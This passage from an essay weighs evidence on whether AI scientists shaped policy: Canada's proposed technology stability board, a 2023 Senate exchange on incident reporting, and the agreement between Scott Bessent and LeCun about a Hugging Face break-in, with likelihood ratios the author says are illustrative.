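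Policymakers may already have been considering the idea. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would collect incident reports and regulate the testing and release of models. Nichols links to an account of the proposal dated 30 September, about two weeks before the letter, so Solomon cannot have got the idea from the published letter. He might have got it from earlier conversations with scientists, since nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian and his government was funding Bengio's institute, but he might equally have got it from officials or other industries.

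Incident reporting has a longer history than either proposal. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal pointed out that aviation regulators collect reports of accidents, while AI companies were not required to report anything. He asked the witnesses whether they would support such a requirement, and all three nodded. This exchange is not an example of scientists influencing policy, because the politician suggested the idea and the scientists endorsed it.

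### Bessent and LeCun

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, shared LeCun's view of the Hugging Face break-in. If he had quoted LeCun, that would suggest another official had chosen an expert who agreed with him. Agreement alone is much weaker evidence, because both men could have reached the same view from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed. Bessent also belonged to an administration that had generally resisted regulating AI, and blaming poor containment gives a government less reason to restrict the models themselves.

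The likelihood ratio used to weigh testimony also applies here. Suppose that an official influenced by LeCun would certainly share his view, and that half of all officials would hold it anyway. Agreement is then 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times as likely if LeCun influenced the official, which would raise the probability of influence from 10% to 18%. If 80% of officials in that administration would hold the view anyway, the ratio is only 1.25 and the probability rises to 12%. These figures are invented, but they show why agreement is the weakest evidence of influence when an official already had good reasons to hold the view. A briefing note from LeCun, or a change in Bessent's account after the two had spoken, would be much stronger evidence.
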